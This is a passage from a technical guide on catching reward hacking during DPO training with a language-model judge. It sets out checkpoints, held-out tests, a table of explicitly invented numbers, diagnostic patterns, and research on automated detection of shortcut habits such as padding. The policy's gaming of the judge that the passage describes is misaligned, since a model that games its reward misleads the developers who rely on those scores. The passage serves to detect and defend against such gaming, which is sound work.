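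For open-ended tasks, developers should hold out a set of prompts and collect new human verdicts on each policy's answers to them. A judge can agree with all the verdicts on earlier answers and still overrate what the policy has since learned to write. Exact labels take less work to maintain, because a known answer stays correct when the policy changes.

### A monitoring plan for one round

Consider one round of DPO with a language-model judge. The developer could proceed as follows:

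1. Set aside 400 open-ended prompts and 400 questions with known answers, and keep both out of the training data.
2. Save checkpoints after a tenth, a quarter and a half of the pass, and at the end. Early checkpoints matter because length and quality can change quickly.
3. At each one, log the training judge's score, accuracy on the known answers, mean length, KL divergence from the original model, and how often a second judge agrees with the first about two answers from the same checkpoint.
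4. Have people compare the most promising checkpoint and the last one with the starting policy, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Start | Quarter of pass | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge prefers new policy to starting one | – | 62% | 74% |
| People prefer new policy to starting one | – | 57% | 51% |
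| Accuracy on known answers | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| Training judge accepts the same answers | 70% | 73% | 84% |
| Mean length in words | 210 | 225 | 330 |
| KL divergence in nats | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| The two judges agree | 79% | 78% | 66% |

After a quarter of the pass, the policy has probably improved. People prefer its answers 57% of the time, nearly three standard errors above an even split, and the answers are only slightly longer. By the end, the training judge's scores are much higher, but people prefer the policy's answers only 51% of the time. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy has grown from 9 points to 25. The developer should keep the earlier checkpoint. The fall from 57% to 51% could still be partly chance, so a direct human comparison of the two checkpoints would be a sensible last check.

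A rising training score with a flat or falling held-out score is the basic sign of gaming. The other measurements help to explain it.

| Training judge's score | Held-out score | Other changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Length steady | Real improvement |
| Up | Up | Length up | Useful detail, padding or both; compare answers of equal length |
| Up | Flat or down | Length or another habit up | Gaming through that habit |
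| Up | Flat or down | Agreement between judges down | A flaw mainly in the training judge |
| Up | Flat or down | Second judge's score also up | A flaw that both judges share |
| Flat or down | Down | KL up | Damage from training, not gaming |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, so falling agreement between judges is a useful warning. But agreement can also fall because the policy's answers have become so similar that there is little difference for the judges to score. Steady agreement is weak reassurance, since judges can make the same mistakes. KL divergence has no value that is safe for every run. It is most useful for comparing checkpoints and tracking total drift over several rounds.

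Someone should also read the highest-scoring answers from early and late in training side by side. A single reply that begins with "Okay" looks harmless, and the problem is obvious only across hundreds of replies. Wang and colleagues automated this comparison with an agent that proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears at different checkpoints, and narrows down when it began to spread. The agent's best version came within 16 steps of the reference point in five of six runs and missed by 82 steps in the other, where the habit spread slowly. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained gaming, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A developer should therefore confirm its findings on the held-out sample before discarding a policy.
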